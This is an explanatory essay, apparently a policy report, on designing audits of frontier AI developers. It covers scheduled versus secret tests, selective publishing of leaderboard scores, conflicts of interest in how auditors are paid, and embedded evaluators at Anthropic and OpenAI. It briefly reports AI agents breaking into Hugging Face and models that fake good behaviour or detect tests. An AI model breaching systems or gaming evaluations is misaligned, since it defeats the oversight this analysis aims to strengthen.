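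Moving scrutiny to the first harm cuts the gap by 17% but weighted harm by only 5%. About 60% of the reduction in the gap comes from the auditor seeing more of the harm, and the rest comes from a fall in the harm itself. But if all three harms mattered equally, moving scrutiny would make things slightly worse, because the unweighted total rises from 2.51 to 2.59. In this example, the move reduces weighted harm only if the first category matters at least 1.5 times as much as each of the others. Auditors of frontier AI do not have agreed weights for comparing harms such as cyberattacks and deception.

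The second and third harms grow here because the auditor now gives them little attention, so the developer does less about them. This is a simpler reason than in Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory, because the developer has plenty of money left in both cases and isn't taking effort from one harm to spend on another. A developer that was also short of engineers would probably neglect the second and third harms further.

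Burnat and Davidson also tested a search procedure that looks for a better way to divide scrutiny, taking into account how the developer will respond. In preliminary simulations, it reduced the gap by 20% to 44% when the harms differed in importance, and by 5% to 14% when the harms were equally important. They do not claim that any real AI audit works this way yet.

### Misreporting between audits

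Developers also choose when to misreport. EU law already requires some firms to report repeatedly, including every six months for the largest online platforms. Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *A benchmark for strategic auditee gaming under continuous compliance monitoring*, simulated a firm that reports a percentage in each of 12 rounds, where a higher figure looks better. An auditor compares some of the reports with the truth. They programmed five ways of misreporting:

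- *Constant bias.* The firm adds 5 points to every report.
- *Timed bias.* It adds 5 points only when it knows that no audit is due.
- *Cherry-picking.* It works out five estimates of the figure, as if from five defensible definitions, and reports the highest.
- *Delay.* It reports the figure from two rounds earlier.
- *Small sample.* When the true figure is below 40%, it uses 100 cases instead of 1,000 and adds 5 points.

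They tried these against five audit policies. The auditor could check one round, every third round, or four rounds picked at random and disclosed to the firm. It could check every third round and also flag any audited report with fewer than 500 cases (a sample-size floor). Or it could start with two scheduled audits and check every round after finding a discrepancy above 4 points (escalation).

The first figure in each cell below is the average round in which the auditor first flagged the firm, with rounds numbered from 0 to 11. The figure in brackets is the misstatement left in unaudited reports, where an error of 5 points on 1,000 cases counts as 50. A dash marks a combination missing from the results table.

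| | One round | Every third round | Four random rounds | Third rounds with a floor | Escalation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant bias | 5.0 (550) | 2.0 (400) | 1.3 (400) | 2.0 (400) | 4.0 (200) |
| Timed bias | never (550) | never (400) | never (400) | never (400) | never (500) |
| Cherry-picking | – | 2.7 (375) | 2.3 (379) | 2.7 (375) | – |
| Delay | – | 6.4 (163) | – | – | – |
| Small sample | never (54) | never (39) | never (40) | 2.0 (39) | never (20) |

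All five policies detect constant bias, but being flagged doesn't make the simulated firm stop, so the errors continue in unaudited rounds. Escalation catches the firm later than auditing every third round does, but it leaves half as much misstatement because the auditor checks every round from then on.

Timed bias evades detection under every policy, including the random one, because the firm knows the dates. Burnat and Davidson then kept the random dates secret. A firm with a constant bias could not avoid them, and the auditor caught it in all 30 runs, as it did a firm that guessed four dates and reported honestly on those. There are 495 ways to choose four rounds out of 12, so a firm is unlikely to guess them all. But a firm that misreported in only one round would have a two-in-three chance of avoiding an audit in that round, so secrecy deters a single lie only if the penalty is at least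 three times the gain.

The bracketed figures for small samples cover only the 100 cases in each report, so they are less reassuring than they look. Counting the 900 cases left out adds about 534 to the figure for every policy.

Repeated audits also produce more mistaken flags. When honest reports contained ordinary sampling noise, the auditor wrongly flagged about 5% of them. Over four audits, that gives an honest firm roughly a 19% chance of being flagged at least once. A stricter test kept that chance to 6.5% or less, but when audits took place every third round, it delayed the detection of cherry-picking from round 2.7 to round 4.2.

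The simulated firms do not choose their strategies, and the benchmark has no gains or penalties. Burnat and Davidson picked the numbers to bring out each weakness. The results show which tricks can work against which audits, but they do not show how often real firms try them.

### Why a small sample can hide a misstatement

The small-sample trick works because a fair auditor has to allow for chance. If Larkmoor says that its monitoring caught 40% of the attacks its own staff planted as a test, an honest figure could differ from the long-run rate by a few points. The benchmark's auditor therefore flags a report only when the discrepancy exceeds

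1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*),

where *p* is the reported rate and *n* the number of cases. With *p* at 40%, the tolerance is 3.0 points for 1,000 cases and 9.6 points for 100. If the true rate is 35%, the auditor flags the first report and accepts the second, although both contain the same 5-point misstatement.

Requiring a minimum sample size helps, but auditing more often doesn't, because each audit applies the same generous tolerance. By the same formula, Larkmoor would need at least 369 cases for a 5-point misstatement to exceed the tolerance, and about 2,300 for a 2-point one, so an auditor has to decide how small a misstatement it wants to catch before it sets the minimum. A minimum also penalises honest firms that have few cases, because a developer with only 60 serious incidents can't report 500.

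For those firms, the auditor could pool reports from several rounds. If Larkmoor used 100 cases every time and always added 5 points, the tolerance for eight reports combined would be 3.4 points, so the auditor could detect the bias. The benchmark's policies instead judge each report separately, without counting earlier reports against the firm. The auditor could also choose the sample itself, so that the firm no longer controls the size of the tolerance.

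### When audits don't take place

All of these policies assume that the auditor carries out the audits it has planned. *Audit Silence and the Capacity Trap* (Lukyanov, 2026) considers a firm that isn't sure its inspector can do so. A functioning inspector can make an audit more likely by trying harder, but a constrained one, perhaps short of staff or legal access, seldom completes an audit however hard it tries. The firm sees only whether an audit happens, and each missed audit makes it more confident that the inspector is constrained.

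In Lukyanov's numerical example, a functioning inspector trying its hardest completes an audit in 80% of periods, and a constrained one in 2%. The firm starts out thinking the two equally likely, so it puts the chance of an audit at 41%. An audit catches a violation nine times in ten. The firm gains 1 from a violation that escapes and loses 4 from one that doesn't, so if it thinks only about the current period, it violates when the chance of an audit is below 22%. One missed audit lowers its estimate from 41% to 15%, and a second lowers it to 5%. (These estimates assume the firm believes that a functioning inspector would be trying its hardest.)

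Lukyanov proves that, under certain conditions, a long enough run of missed audits leads every firm that isn't committed to compliance to violate, even though the inspector is functioning and making its greatest effort. He calls this a capacity trap. Firms that care more about the future keep complying for longer, because in the model a detected violation ends the relationship and all later profits. In his example, 61 missed audits in a row guarantee the trap if both sides value next period's payoffs at half of today's, and 575 guarantee it if they value them at 90%. His proof applies only once a run reaches these lengths, and firms could start violating much sooner.

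A single completed audit does a lot to restore deterrence. After two missed audits, a completed audit that finds nothing would raise the firm's estimate of the chance of another from 5% to 51%, because a constrained inspector rarely completes one. Consistency also helps. If the two inspectors completed audits in 10% and 72% of periods, the firm's first estimate would still be 41%, but one missed audit would lower it only to 25%, which is enough to keep the firm honest for now. An AI auditor with uncertain funding might therefore do better to promise two audits a year and carry them out than to promise four and miss some. This is inferred from a theorem, and there is no field evidence for it from AI yet.

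### Polluted air and dirty factories

Field evidence on predictable inspection dates comes from the US Clean Air Act, under which many air-quality monitors run one day in six on a fixed cycle. Using satellite data, Zou (2021) found in *Unwatched Pollution* that air in the same areas was significantly worse on days when the monitors were off. Pollution fell briefly on monitored days, especially during periods of high pollution, when a city was most at risk of breaching the standard. Cities also issued more air-quality warnings on monitored days, which suggests that local governments helped to coordinate the reductions. According to a summary by the American Economic Association, the counties with the largest differences were strongly associated with wood-product manufacturing and mining.

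Like the simulated firm, the cities timed their behaviour around monitoring, but they changed their emissions instead of misreporting them. The air really was cleaner on monitored days, but the record was misleading because regulators treated those days as representative of the other five.

A local agency that runs its own monitors can also turn them off when it expects bad air. In *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021) tested more than 1,300 American monitors for signs of this and found suspicious clusters in 14 metropolitan areas, though statistics can't prove intent. They also considered filling the gaps with satellite data and estimates from other monitors. An AI auditor could similarly ask for a second set of records that the developer can't switch off, such as a cloud provider's logs.

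Random inspections are harder to predict than scheduled ones, but they can be less effective than inspections aimed at likely offenders. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2018) reports an experiment in India in which an environmental regulator doubled the rate of inspection for one group of industrial plants and chose the extra visits at random. The plants became only slightly more compliant. The random visits found fewer extreme polluters than the visits the regulator chose itself, because the regulator concentrated on the plants it expected to pollute most. Some of those could receive ten inspections in a year, while half of all plants received fewer than one. The researchers estimated that an inspection chosen by the regulator reduced pollution three times as much as a random one. That estimate depends on an economic model as well as the experiment,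 but the experiment measured the weak effect of the extra visits directly.

The American and Indian findings are compatible, because an auditor can use its suspicions to choose what to inspect without announcing the date. American polluters knew when the monitors would run, and the Indian regulator knew roughly which plants to suspect.

The value of discretion to an AI auditor depends on how accurate its suspicions are. The Indian regulator had years of experience with many similar plants, whereas an AI auditor has only a handful of developers and little history to learn from. If its suspicions come mainly from what developers disclose, targeting inspections this way will discourage disclosure. Discretion also lets an inspector go easy on its friends. For now it seems sensible to target most inspections using the evidence and choose a smaller share at random, then increase the targeted share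 if those inspections keep finding more than the random ones.

### Announced tests and secret tests

An auditor must also decide whether to tell developers what it will test. *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test* (Edward Lazear, 2006) compares exams with police on the roads. If there are few police, it may be best to announce where they are, because at least nobody will speed there. If there are many, or fines are high, secrecy is better, because drivers will then obey the limit everywhere.

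The same reasoning applies to Larkmoor. Suppose its model has ten hazards and the auditor can test two. Leaving out the safeguard for one hazard saves Larkmoor 4, and failing a test on that hazard costs it 10.

If the auditor announces the two tests, Larkmoor builds two safeguards. If the auditor keeps them secret, each hazard has a 20% chance of being tested and an expected penalty of 2, so Larkmoor builds none. Raising the penalty to 25 raises the expected penalty per hazard to 5, and Larkmoor then builds all ten safeguards if the tests are secret, but still only two if they are announced.

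The auditor can also reveal part of the plan. With the penalty at 10, it could name four hazards and test two of them at random. Each named hazard then has a 50% chance of being tested and an expected penalty of 5, so Larkmoor builds four safeguards, twice as many as under full disclosure. But Larkmoor also learns that it can ignore the other six hazards without penalty. If any of those six could kill many people, the auditor should seek a larger penalty or budget before publishing the list.

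In *Strategic Evaluation*, Truong, Wang and colleagues argue for secrecy on different grounds, that the auditor may not know everything that matters. In their model, an evaluator has test tasks for only some of the capabilities society cares about, and the developer may know of others. If the evaluator publishes a fixed set of tasks, the developer has no reason to train its model for anything else. If the evaluator instead draws one task at random from a private set, the developer does best by preparing for everything it believes might be in the set, which can include capabilities the evaluator has no test for.

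They prove that the loss to society under the secret test is at most proportional to the distance between what the developer expects and what society needs. A developer that correctly guesses that the private set is narrow will therefore prepare narrowly, and keeping the set secret helps little. Their developer also has to produce some AI model and chooses only what it will be good at, whereas Larkmoor can save money by doing nothing. Secrecy therefore works better in their model than in Lazear's when the stakes are low.

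Each secret test also reveals some tasks to the developer. Truong and colleagues give an upper limit on the resulting damage, which depends on the share of possible tasks the developer has seen. With 400 possible tasks, an evaluator that reveals one per round reaches about 2% of the maximum damage after ten rounds, while one that reveals 32 per round reaches 44%. But a score based on one task is extremely noisy, and using 32 makes the random error almost six times smaller. The evaluator can limit the damage by continually adding tasks in areas it has neglected. In simulations based on the results of 48 AI systems on an existing benchmark, the worst results came from publishing many tasks and seldom updating them, which Truong and colleagues believe many public benchmarks do. They acknowledge that private tests are harder for outsiders to check.

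Besides keeping a metric secret, auditors can design it to be harder to game. Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Gaming the Metric, Not the Harm*, examine a published safety score for a platform that recommends content. An automatic detector scores each post, and the platform passes if the average score of the posts it shows is at most 0.20. If a harmful post scores 0.85 and an equally harmful rewording scores 0.10, the platform can pass by showing everyone the rewording. The paper proposes grouping equivalent versions and giving each one the highest score in its group. If every harmful group contains a version that scores at least 0.85, harmful posts can then make up at most about 24% of what a passing platform shows (0.20 divided by 0.85), compared with up to 100% under the original rule.

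An AI auditor could do something similar by putting each dangerous request to a model in 20 different wordings and recording the worst answer. It could then publish the full rule, and a developer would gain nothing by fixing only 19 of the wordings. The theorem covers only the versions the auditor has grouped together, so the audit would still miss a harmful twenty-first wording. Taking the worst score also raises the false-positive rate, because a harmless group is treated as dangerous if the detector is wrong about any one of its members.

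### Publishing only the best result

Developers have secrets of their own, including how many times they took a test before they published a score. Chatbot Arena is a popular website where visitors put a question to two anonymous AI models and vote for the better answer, and the votes determine a public ranking. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, found that some companies had tested many versions of a model privately on the site and then published the score of only one. They counted 27 private versions from Meta shortly before it released Llama 4. (Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which competes in the ranking, and they disclosed this.)

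To see how much a company could gain from this, they submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. They also ran simulations, but their paper gives conflicting results. In one place it reports a gain of about 100 points from testing 10 versions, and in another a gain of about 50 points from testing 20.

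LMArena, the company behind the site, objected in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, pointing out that the size of the simulated gain depends on a variance that the researchers chose arbitrarily. It estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking to nothing as new votes come in. It also argued that the identical copies' scores were within the margin of error, that any company could test privately, and that its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024.

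LMArena is right that a difference of 17 points is unremarkable, because each copy's score had a 95% interval of about 21 points either way. But a company that publishes only its best score benefits from this noise. With errors of that size, the highest of 10 identical copies would score about 17 points too high on average, and the highest of 27 about 22. More votes reduce the gain, as LMArena says, but only if the site collects them after the company has chosen which score to publish.

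Private testing also has an advantage that new votes do not remove. If the versions really differ, the company can find the one that Arena's visitors like best, and its higher score will last. LMArena considers this good because it helps companies find their best models. Singh and colleagues fear that companies are fitting their models to the site. They found that training a model on Arena data raised its win rate on a related test, ArenaHard, from 23.5% to 49.9%, with limited benefits elsewhere. LMArena replied that ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 questions marked by an AI, so the result is weak evidence about the live ranking. The two sides disagree partly about whether a high score means a good model. There is more reason to doubt this for safety tests, because a company that picks the safest-looking of 27 versions may have found either the safest one or the one that is best at detecting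 the test.

Choosing which results to publish also makes a pass mark easier to reach, much as retests do. If Larkmoor submitted five versions of a model that should fail, each with the earlier 28% chance of passing by luck, and published only the best result, it would have about an 81% chance of reporting a pass.

Singh and colleagues asked the site to publish every score, including those of private versions, and to limit private versions, suggesting a maximum of three at a time. LMArena promised a smaller change. If a company had tested more than 10 versions in parallel, the site would mark the score as provisional until 2,000 new votes had come in. The site, now called Arena, goes further in one respect in its rules of 30 April 2026 (Arena, 2026). If a company tested a model anonymously before release, the site treats the model's score as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. The site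 also won't stop a test of a public model once it has begun. But companies can still test several versions before release with no stated limit, withdraw them, and receive the results privately.

The new rules therefore deal with luck better than with selection. A developer may have good reasons to test privately, since it can find and fix faults before release. A safety auditor could allow this and still require the developer to register each official attempt before it starts and to publish the number of attempts beside the final score. Readers could then take into account that a result was the best of 27.

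## Choosing who appoints and pays the auditor

Registering every attempt helps only if the auditor is willing to publish how many there were. So far, Larkmoor's auditor has had no reason to please Larkmoor. In many industries, though, the audited company chooses its auditor, pays the fee and decides whether to hire the same firm again. In *Outsider Oversight*, Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022) surveyed audit systems in fields such as finance, health care and environmental protection, and warned that AI audits could repeat their conflicts of interest.

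Suppose Larkmoor's future business is worth 5 to the auditor. The auditor has a 90% chance of keeping the client if it clears Larkmoor and a 30% chance if it upholds a violation, so suppressing a finding is worth 0.6 × 5 = 3. If there is a 5% chance that someone exposes the suppression, and the auditor then loses 40 in reputation, the expected loss is 2, so the auditor does better by keeping quiet. It would report honestly if the chance of exposure were above 7.5%, or if its report had no effect on its future work.

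Larkmoor still gains 4 from a false claim and loses 10 from an upheld finding. Against an honest auditor who catches 80% of false claims and never rejects a true one, a false claim is worth 4 − 8 = −4. If Larkmoor expects the auditor to suppress three-quarters of what it finds, the chance of an upheld finding falls to 20% and the same claim is worth 4 − 2 = 2. Larkmoor then makes the claim, so the auditor's leniency causes violations as well as hiding them.

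This can happen even if every auditor reports honestly. Suppose the share of false claims that auditors catch is spread evenly between 30% and 90%. If Larkmoor can choose its auditor, it hires the one that catches 30% and expects to lose only 3 by cheating. If someone else draws the auditor at random, Larkmoor expects to lose 6 by cheating, so it complies. The draw should happen after Larkmoor makes its claim, because a developer that already knew it had the most lenient auditor would cheat.

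### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on appointing and paying auditors comes from Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, where plants with a high potential to pollute must submit an environmental audit every year. Under the old system, each plant hired and paid its own auditor. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, who also ran the Indian experiment with random inspections, describe what happened when the state changed this in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). They worked with the state's pollution regulator and 473 plants for two years. About half the plants, chosen at random, kept the old system. For the others, the experiment made four changes:

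- *Random assignment.* Plants no longer chose their auditors.
- *Central payment.* A common fund paid auditors a fixed fee, high enough to cover the cost of taking proper measurements.
- *Back-checks.* Technical staff from engineering colleges revisited a random sample of the audited plants and took the same readings again.
- *Incentive pay.* In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to those of the back-checks.

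Auditors under the old system reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, a form of air pollution, but the researchers' own measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the auditors' readings were just below the limit, as we would expect if auditors wanted plants to pass without reporting suspiciously low pollution.

By these figures, auditors under the old system reported at most 7 of every 59 violations, a sensitivity of about 12%. Even if they never wrongly reported a clean plant, the penalty would have to be more than eight times the gain from a violation to deter it.

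Under the new system, auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report a reading as compliant. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more truthfully on the plants that hadn't hired them. This suggests that the arrangement mattered more than the auditors' skill or character. The plants also cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, which is modest compared with the differences between plants, and the worst polluters made most of the reductions.

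The experiment cannot show which change caused the results, because plants in the new system got all of them. Random assignment alone might have been enough, because an auditor no longer lost a client by writing a harsh report. Back-checks alone might have been enough, because they made lying risky. The larger fee may also have mattered, because an auditor on a very low fee can hardly afford to take measurements. Comparing the two years does not isolate the effect of incentive pay, which started a year after the rest, because by then auditors had also had a year to learn that the back-checks were real.

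AI auditors could copy all four changes, but back-checks would be the hardest. A second team can measure the same chimney a few weeks later and expect a similar reading. It is much less clear what a second team should find when it checks whether a model has "attempted subversion", and two honest teams might disagree.

### Paying auditors for what they find

Gujarat's incentive pay rewarded accuracy, so auditors earned as much for correctly passing a clean plant as for correctly failing a dirty one. *Both eyes open* (Bova et al., 2024) argues that it would be a mistake for governments to reward auditors of AI developers only for catching violators.

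In the model, an auditor can invest in good tools and staff, at a net cost of 1, or save the money and catch nothing. AI companies can tell which kind of auditor they face, but the government can't. Some companies take safety precautions only when the auditor is good. The table shows the auditor's profit under three payment rules when companies behave this way, using an invented reward of 2.

| The government pays 2 | Good auditor, so the company is safe | Weak auditor, so the company is unsafe |
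|---|---|---|
| to every auditor | 1 | 2 |
| only for catching an unsafe company | −1 | 0 |
| unless it finds that the auditor missed one | 1 | 0 |

Under the first two rules, a weak auditor earns more than a good one. The second rule, which Bova et al. call Adversarial Incentives, fails because a good auditor would profit only if companies stayed unsafe despite its audits, and those audits deter unsafe behaviour. The third rule, Vigilant Incentives, rewards the auditor when there is nothing to find.

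The zero in the bottom row assumes that the government always discovers missed violations. If it discovers only half of them, the weak auditor earns 1 on average, as much as the good one. The rule works only if the reward multiplied by the chance of discovery exceeds the cost of good auditing, so the government must be able to monitor AI companies fairly well itself, as Bova et al. acknowledge.

Good auditors may also make companies too cautious. Suppose a company can develop AI twice as fast by skipping precautions. In the model, two companies that both do this earn more on average than two careful ones if the risk of disaster is below 50%. At a risk of 30%, for instance, they earn 40% more. But a careful company tends to lose the race to a reckless one, so without auditors, companies that imitate whoever earns most become careful only if the risk is above about 83%. Auditing therefore makes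 the companies better off when the risk is between 50% and 83%, but below 50% it slows them down for no benefit. Bova et al. call this overregulation.

Few people outside those companies would call a 30% risk of disaster low. The 50% line counts only the companies' own payoffs, and it would be much lower if the disaster also hurt other people. Overregulation is then a smaller danger, but it remains one for harmless systems. Governments must choose payment rules before they know whether a system is harmless. Bova et al. find that careful design can reduce overregulation with little effect on risk, and that private auditors balance the two better than direct government regulation does.

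These results come from a model in which successful strategies spread among 50 auditors and 50 AI companies. Reducing the number of companies to about 10 weakened the benefits of paying auditors, and few large developers build frontier AI.

### Checking the auditor's work

Someone also has to check whether auditors have missed violations. In the United States, audit firms mostly reviewed one another's work until 2002, when the Sarbanes-Oxley Act created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to inspect the auditors of listed companies.

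*Audit the Auditors* (Gao, Lu and Yang, 2026) compares simplified versions of two ways to check an auditor's work. An expert reviewer gets a hint about whether an audit has gone wrong, then decides how thoroughly to check it. An inspector gets no hint but commits in advance to a fixed amount of checking. In both versions, the auditor loses money if a check shows that it approved a false report, so it works harder when it expects more checking.

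The table below applies their equations to invented costs. Half of the companies' reports are false.

| Reviewer | Auditor catches a false report | Reviewer catches one that the auditor missed | False reports that get past both |
|---|---|---|---|
| No hint, no commitment | 16% | 36% | 53% |
| No hint, commits in advance | 22% | 48% | 40% |
| Perfect hint, no commitment | 36% | 80% | 13% |

A reviewer's commitment to checking audits helps because the auditor responds to it. A perfect hint about which audits failed helps more, because the reviewer can concentrate on those audits and the auditor knows it. Gao and colleagues prove that the hint must be good enough for an expert reviewer to be a better choice than one who commits to checking. Expensive checks favour commitment, because an expert who can choose whether to check will often choose not to. The reviewer in their paper also has a strong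 reason to want the truth, since it bears the loss from a false report, but real audit firms reviewing one another might be lenient in the hope of lenient treatment in return.

Frontier AI currently probably resembles the case for commitment. Shenoy and colleagues' human auditors could barely tell sabotaged research from sound research, so an expert's hint that an AI audit has failed may not be very reliable. Rechecking is also expensive, because the second team needs access to the developer's systems too. Rechecking a fixed share of audits, as in Gujarat, therefore seems a better start than review by other evaluators. This inference comes from a theory of financial auditing and has not been tested in AI.

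### What the assessors may see and publish

OpenAI and Anthropic both choose their own assessors. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that both companies had also sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, because they were worried about trade secrets. A person familiar with the talks told Reuters that Anthropic had recently become more open.

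The terms now differ between the two companies and between assessors at the same company. The table compares three arrangements.

| | Apollo Research at OpenAI | METR at Anthropic | SecureBio at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Material relevant to four claims, which OpenAI may withhold for technical, security or intellectual-property reasons | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessors have, except customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture | For a review of one chapter of a risk report |
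| Publication | Two reports, with limits on what staff have said | No approval needed | Anthropic must approve |
| Redactions | Confidential information, but not a finding simply because it is unfavourable | Narrow categories | Covered by approval |
| Right to object | May explain how redactions affect its conclusions | May question redactions publicly | Not part of this tier |

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company gives evaluators deep access and lets them report their conclusions because it can't publish everything relevant to safety. Six METR employees have desks and company computers at Anthropic. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with these six as they would with a colleague. METR's other researchers can't see the team's work, even if they work with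 Anthropic on something else.

OpenAI has more control over what its assessors come across. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, reports that OpenAI often approves the members of an assessor's team and chooses which employees they can speak to. If an employee not on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. NPR quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, as saying that none of the assessors can see OpenAI's internal Slack messages. She thinks interviews matter because employees "help you find your blind spots". OpenAI told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to people not on the list, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time.

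The other assessors at OpenAI also have limits. METR can set its own priorities, but only within one large training run. OpenAI acknowledges that this is narrower than METR had proposed. According to thezvi, Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

Apollo's rule on interviews is the most unusual. Apollo can publish what an employee tells it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. This protects OpenAI from an employee who has misunderstood something, but it also lets OpenAI suppress a true statement that only its staff could prove. Apollo is allowed to report that OpenAI refused to confirm something, which gives OpenAI some reason not to refuse.

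Anthropic's terms for METR are clearly better for outside readers than Apollo's terms at OpenAI. They restrict what METR can disclose more than what it can learn, and they let METR object in public. But METR is the only one of Anthropic's assessors with these terms. Reuters reports that the others are at an early stage, with less access and weaker publication rights.

Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, though it admits the comparison is imperfect. One difference is that a bank can't dismiss its examiners. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check, partly because Anthropic can take back any authority it has given METR.

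### Who pays the evaluators

METR says it accepts no funding from AI companies or their executives (AFP, *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*). This policy avoids the most obvious conflict of interest. METR raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, compared with contributions of $13.6 million in all of 2024 (CNBC, 2026).

It also took no payment from OpenAI for investigating an attack in July, when OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The investigators had six days on OpenAI's premises. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) begins by stating that, apart from the redactions it notes, OpenAI removed nothing important to its conclusions.

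Refusing fees doesn't make an evaluator fully independent. In the opening example, the auditor's future business was worth 5. For METR the equivalent is future access, because a nonprofit that exists to study frontier models can't do much of its work if developers shut it out. *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, an older post, says that AI companies also gave METR computing credits for evaluation research. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, has questioned METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. Gyges quotes METR's own disclosure that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and argues that an accountant with ties this close would probably have to step aside.

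METR's published work so far doesn't look especially lenient. In its review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR (2026) agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from a model automating research was very low, but called the report's evidence inadequate to establish this. A captured auditor could easily have left out that criticism. But a handful of reviews can't settle whether METR is lenient, and outsiders can't see what it decided not to pursue.

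Accenture's position is different because Anthropic pays it directly. Anthropic says it does this because the work is urgent, and that in the long run the money should come from pooled or government sources. Accenture also sells Anthropic's products. Anthropic (2025) announced a separate deal with Accenture to form a joint business group and train about 30,000 Accenture staff to use Claude.

More than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, signed a letter on the day Anthropic announced the evaluation deal. According to AFP, their minimum conditions for an independent evaluator are that AI companies do not own or govern it, that it has no other significant commercial business with them, and that its payment does not depend on its findings. Accenture appears to fail the second condition. It could presumably survive losing Anthropic as a client, which a small evaluator might not, but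 the people running the joint business would still have something to lose from a harsh report.

Less is public about what OpenAI pays its four new assessors. According to a summary by the marketing firm Stan Ventures, OpenAI's earlier terms gave outside testers money or subsidised computing and did not link payment to the results. Such terms rule out a bonus for favourable results, but an assessor could still hope that favourable results will bring more work.

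### The dismissals at OpenAI

Assessors depend on employees who will talk to them, no matter who pays the assessors. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Balesni and Korbak had worked on the Hugging Face investigation, and Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for the outside investigators.

KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) gives both accounts. Korbak says that OpenAI told him it was firing him for how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. In a post reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he adds that talking to METR was his job. He believes he was really fired for warning that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its AI agents think. Balesni says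 that OpenAI accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations, and he denies sharing any intellectual property.

Wang says OpenAI dismissed her for opening an executive's email. She says she had once needed access to the inbox for work and could not get the IT department to remove that access. All three described the official reasons as a pretext.

OpenAI says the three safety researchers it fired broke clear policies on sensitive information more than once, and that their misconduct went beyond their dealings with an outside evaluator. Its research leaders wrote, in a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*, that an internal investigation had found a breach of trust "beyond what's outlined in the letter" the researchers had published. They said OpenAI had never dismissed anyone for raising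 safety concerns and remained committed to embedded assessors. OpenAI generally keeps employment matters private and did not say what the breach was. METR declined to comment.

Outsiders can't tell from this who is right. The researchers may have broken rules that the company is entitled to enforce. But even if OpenAI's account is accurate, the dismissals could make employees less willing to talk to auditors, because the remaining staff don't know what the three did either. An employee gains little personally from telling an assessor about a problem, so even a small perceived risk of dismissal may keep them quiet. Balesni says former colleagues have told him they are afraid to speak.

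The researchers' letter asked OpenAI to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. Zvi, in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, calls the clarity of those rules a key early test of whether OpenAI wants to repair the damage. Clear rules would also help OpenAI, since it could point to the one an employee had broken. For embedded assessors, the rules would also have to cover private conversations with employees. METR has asked all developers to allow private staff interviews, but Apollo must involve OpenAI when an unapproved employee contacts it, which works against this.

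### The case for letting developers choose

Developers have good reasons to want to choose their auditors, since few organisations are qualified. METR, one of the best known, has fewer than 50 full-time employees. An auditor who doesn't know how a model might fake good behaviour could miss important problems and still issue a reassuring report. Assigning auditors at random from a pool that includes weak ones might therefore produce worse audits than letting developers choose among good ones, even though developers have a stake in the result.

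Confidentiality is another reason for developers to choose their own auditors. Anthropic withholds the details of its model architecture partly because its evaluators may also work for competitors. Attackers also target evaluators. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key for using public models, but METR believes that no sensitive information leaked. A developer that has to admit an auditor it doesn't trust will probably share as little as it can.

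Voluntary arrangements can also start quickly. Anthropic had METR's team in place within five weeks of promising embedded evaluators, while legislation can take years. Andrew Freedman, who runs the policy nonprofit Fathom, told CNBC that companies and evaluators would find it "really difficult" to work out these arrangements on their own, but that the practice was worth having until governments act.

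All of this supports giving developers a say in who is qualified and trustworthy, but it doesn't show that they should choose among the qualified auditors or decide whether to reappoint the same one.

### Other ways to appoint and pay

Fathom wants governments to license independent verification organisations, which are private bodies that check whether developers meet safety goals. Freedman argues that without government oversight, evaluators would depend on large AI companies for income and "start rubber-stamping stuff". The FRONTIER Act bill takes this approach and would have verification organisations report to federal overseers. A Connecticut pilot lets a state agency approve up to five such organisations. Their certificates would help a company in court but would not fully protect it from liability. CNBC reports that California's governor has signed two related bills, one of which sets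 up a registry of AI auditors.

But a licence doesn't remove the conflict of interest. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* points out that developers would typically still choose and pay the organisations that certify them. In the opening example, an auditor exposed for suppressing a finding loses 40. The threat of losing a licence could raise that loss to more than 60, just enough to make honesty worthwhile, but only if the regulator exposes at least one suppressed finding in 20.

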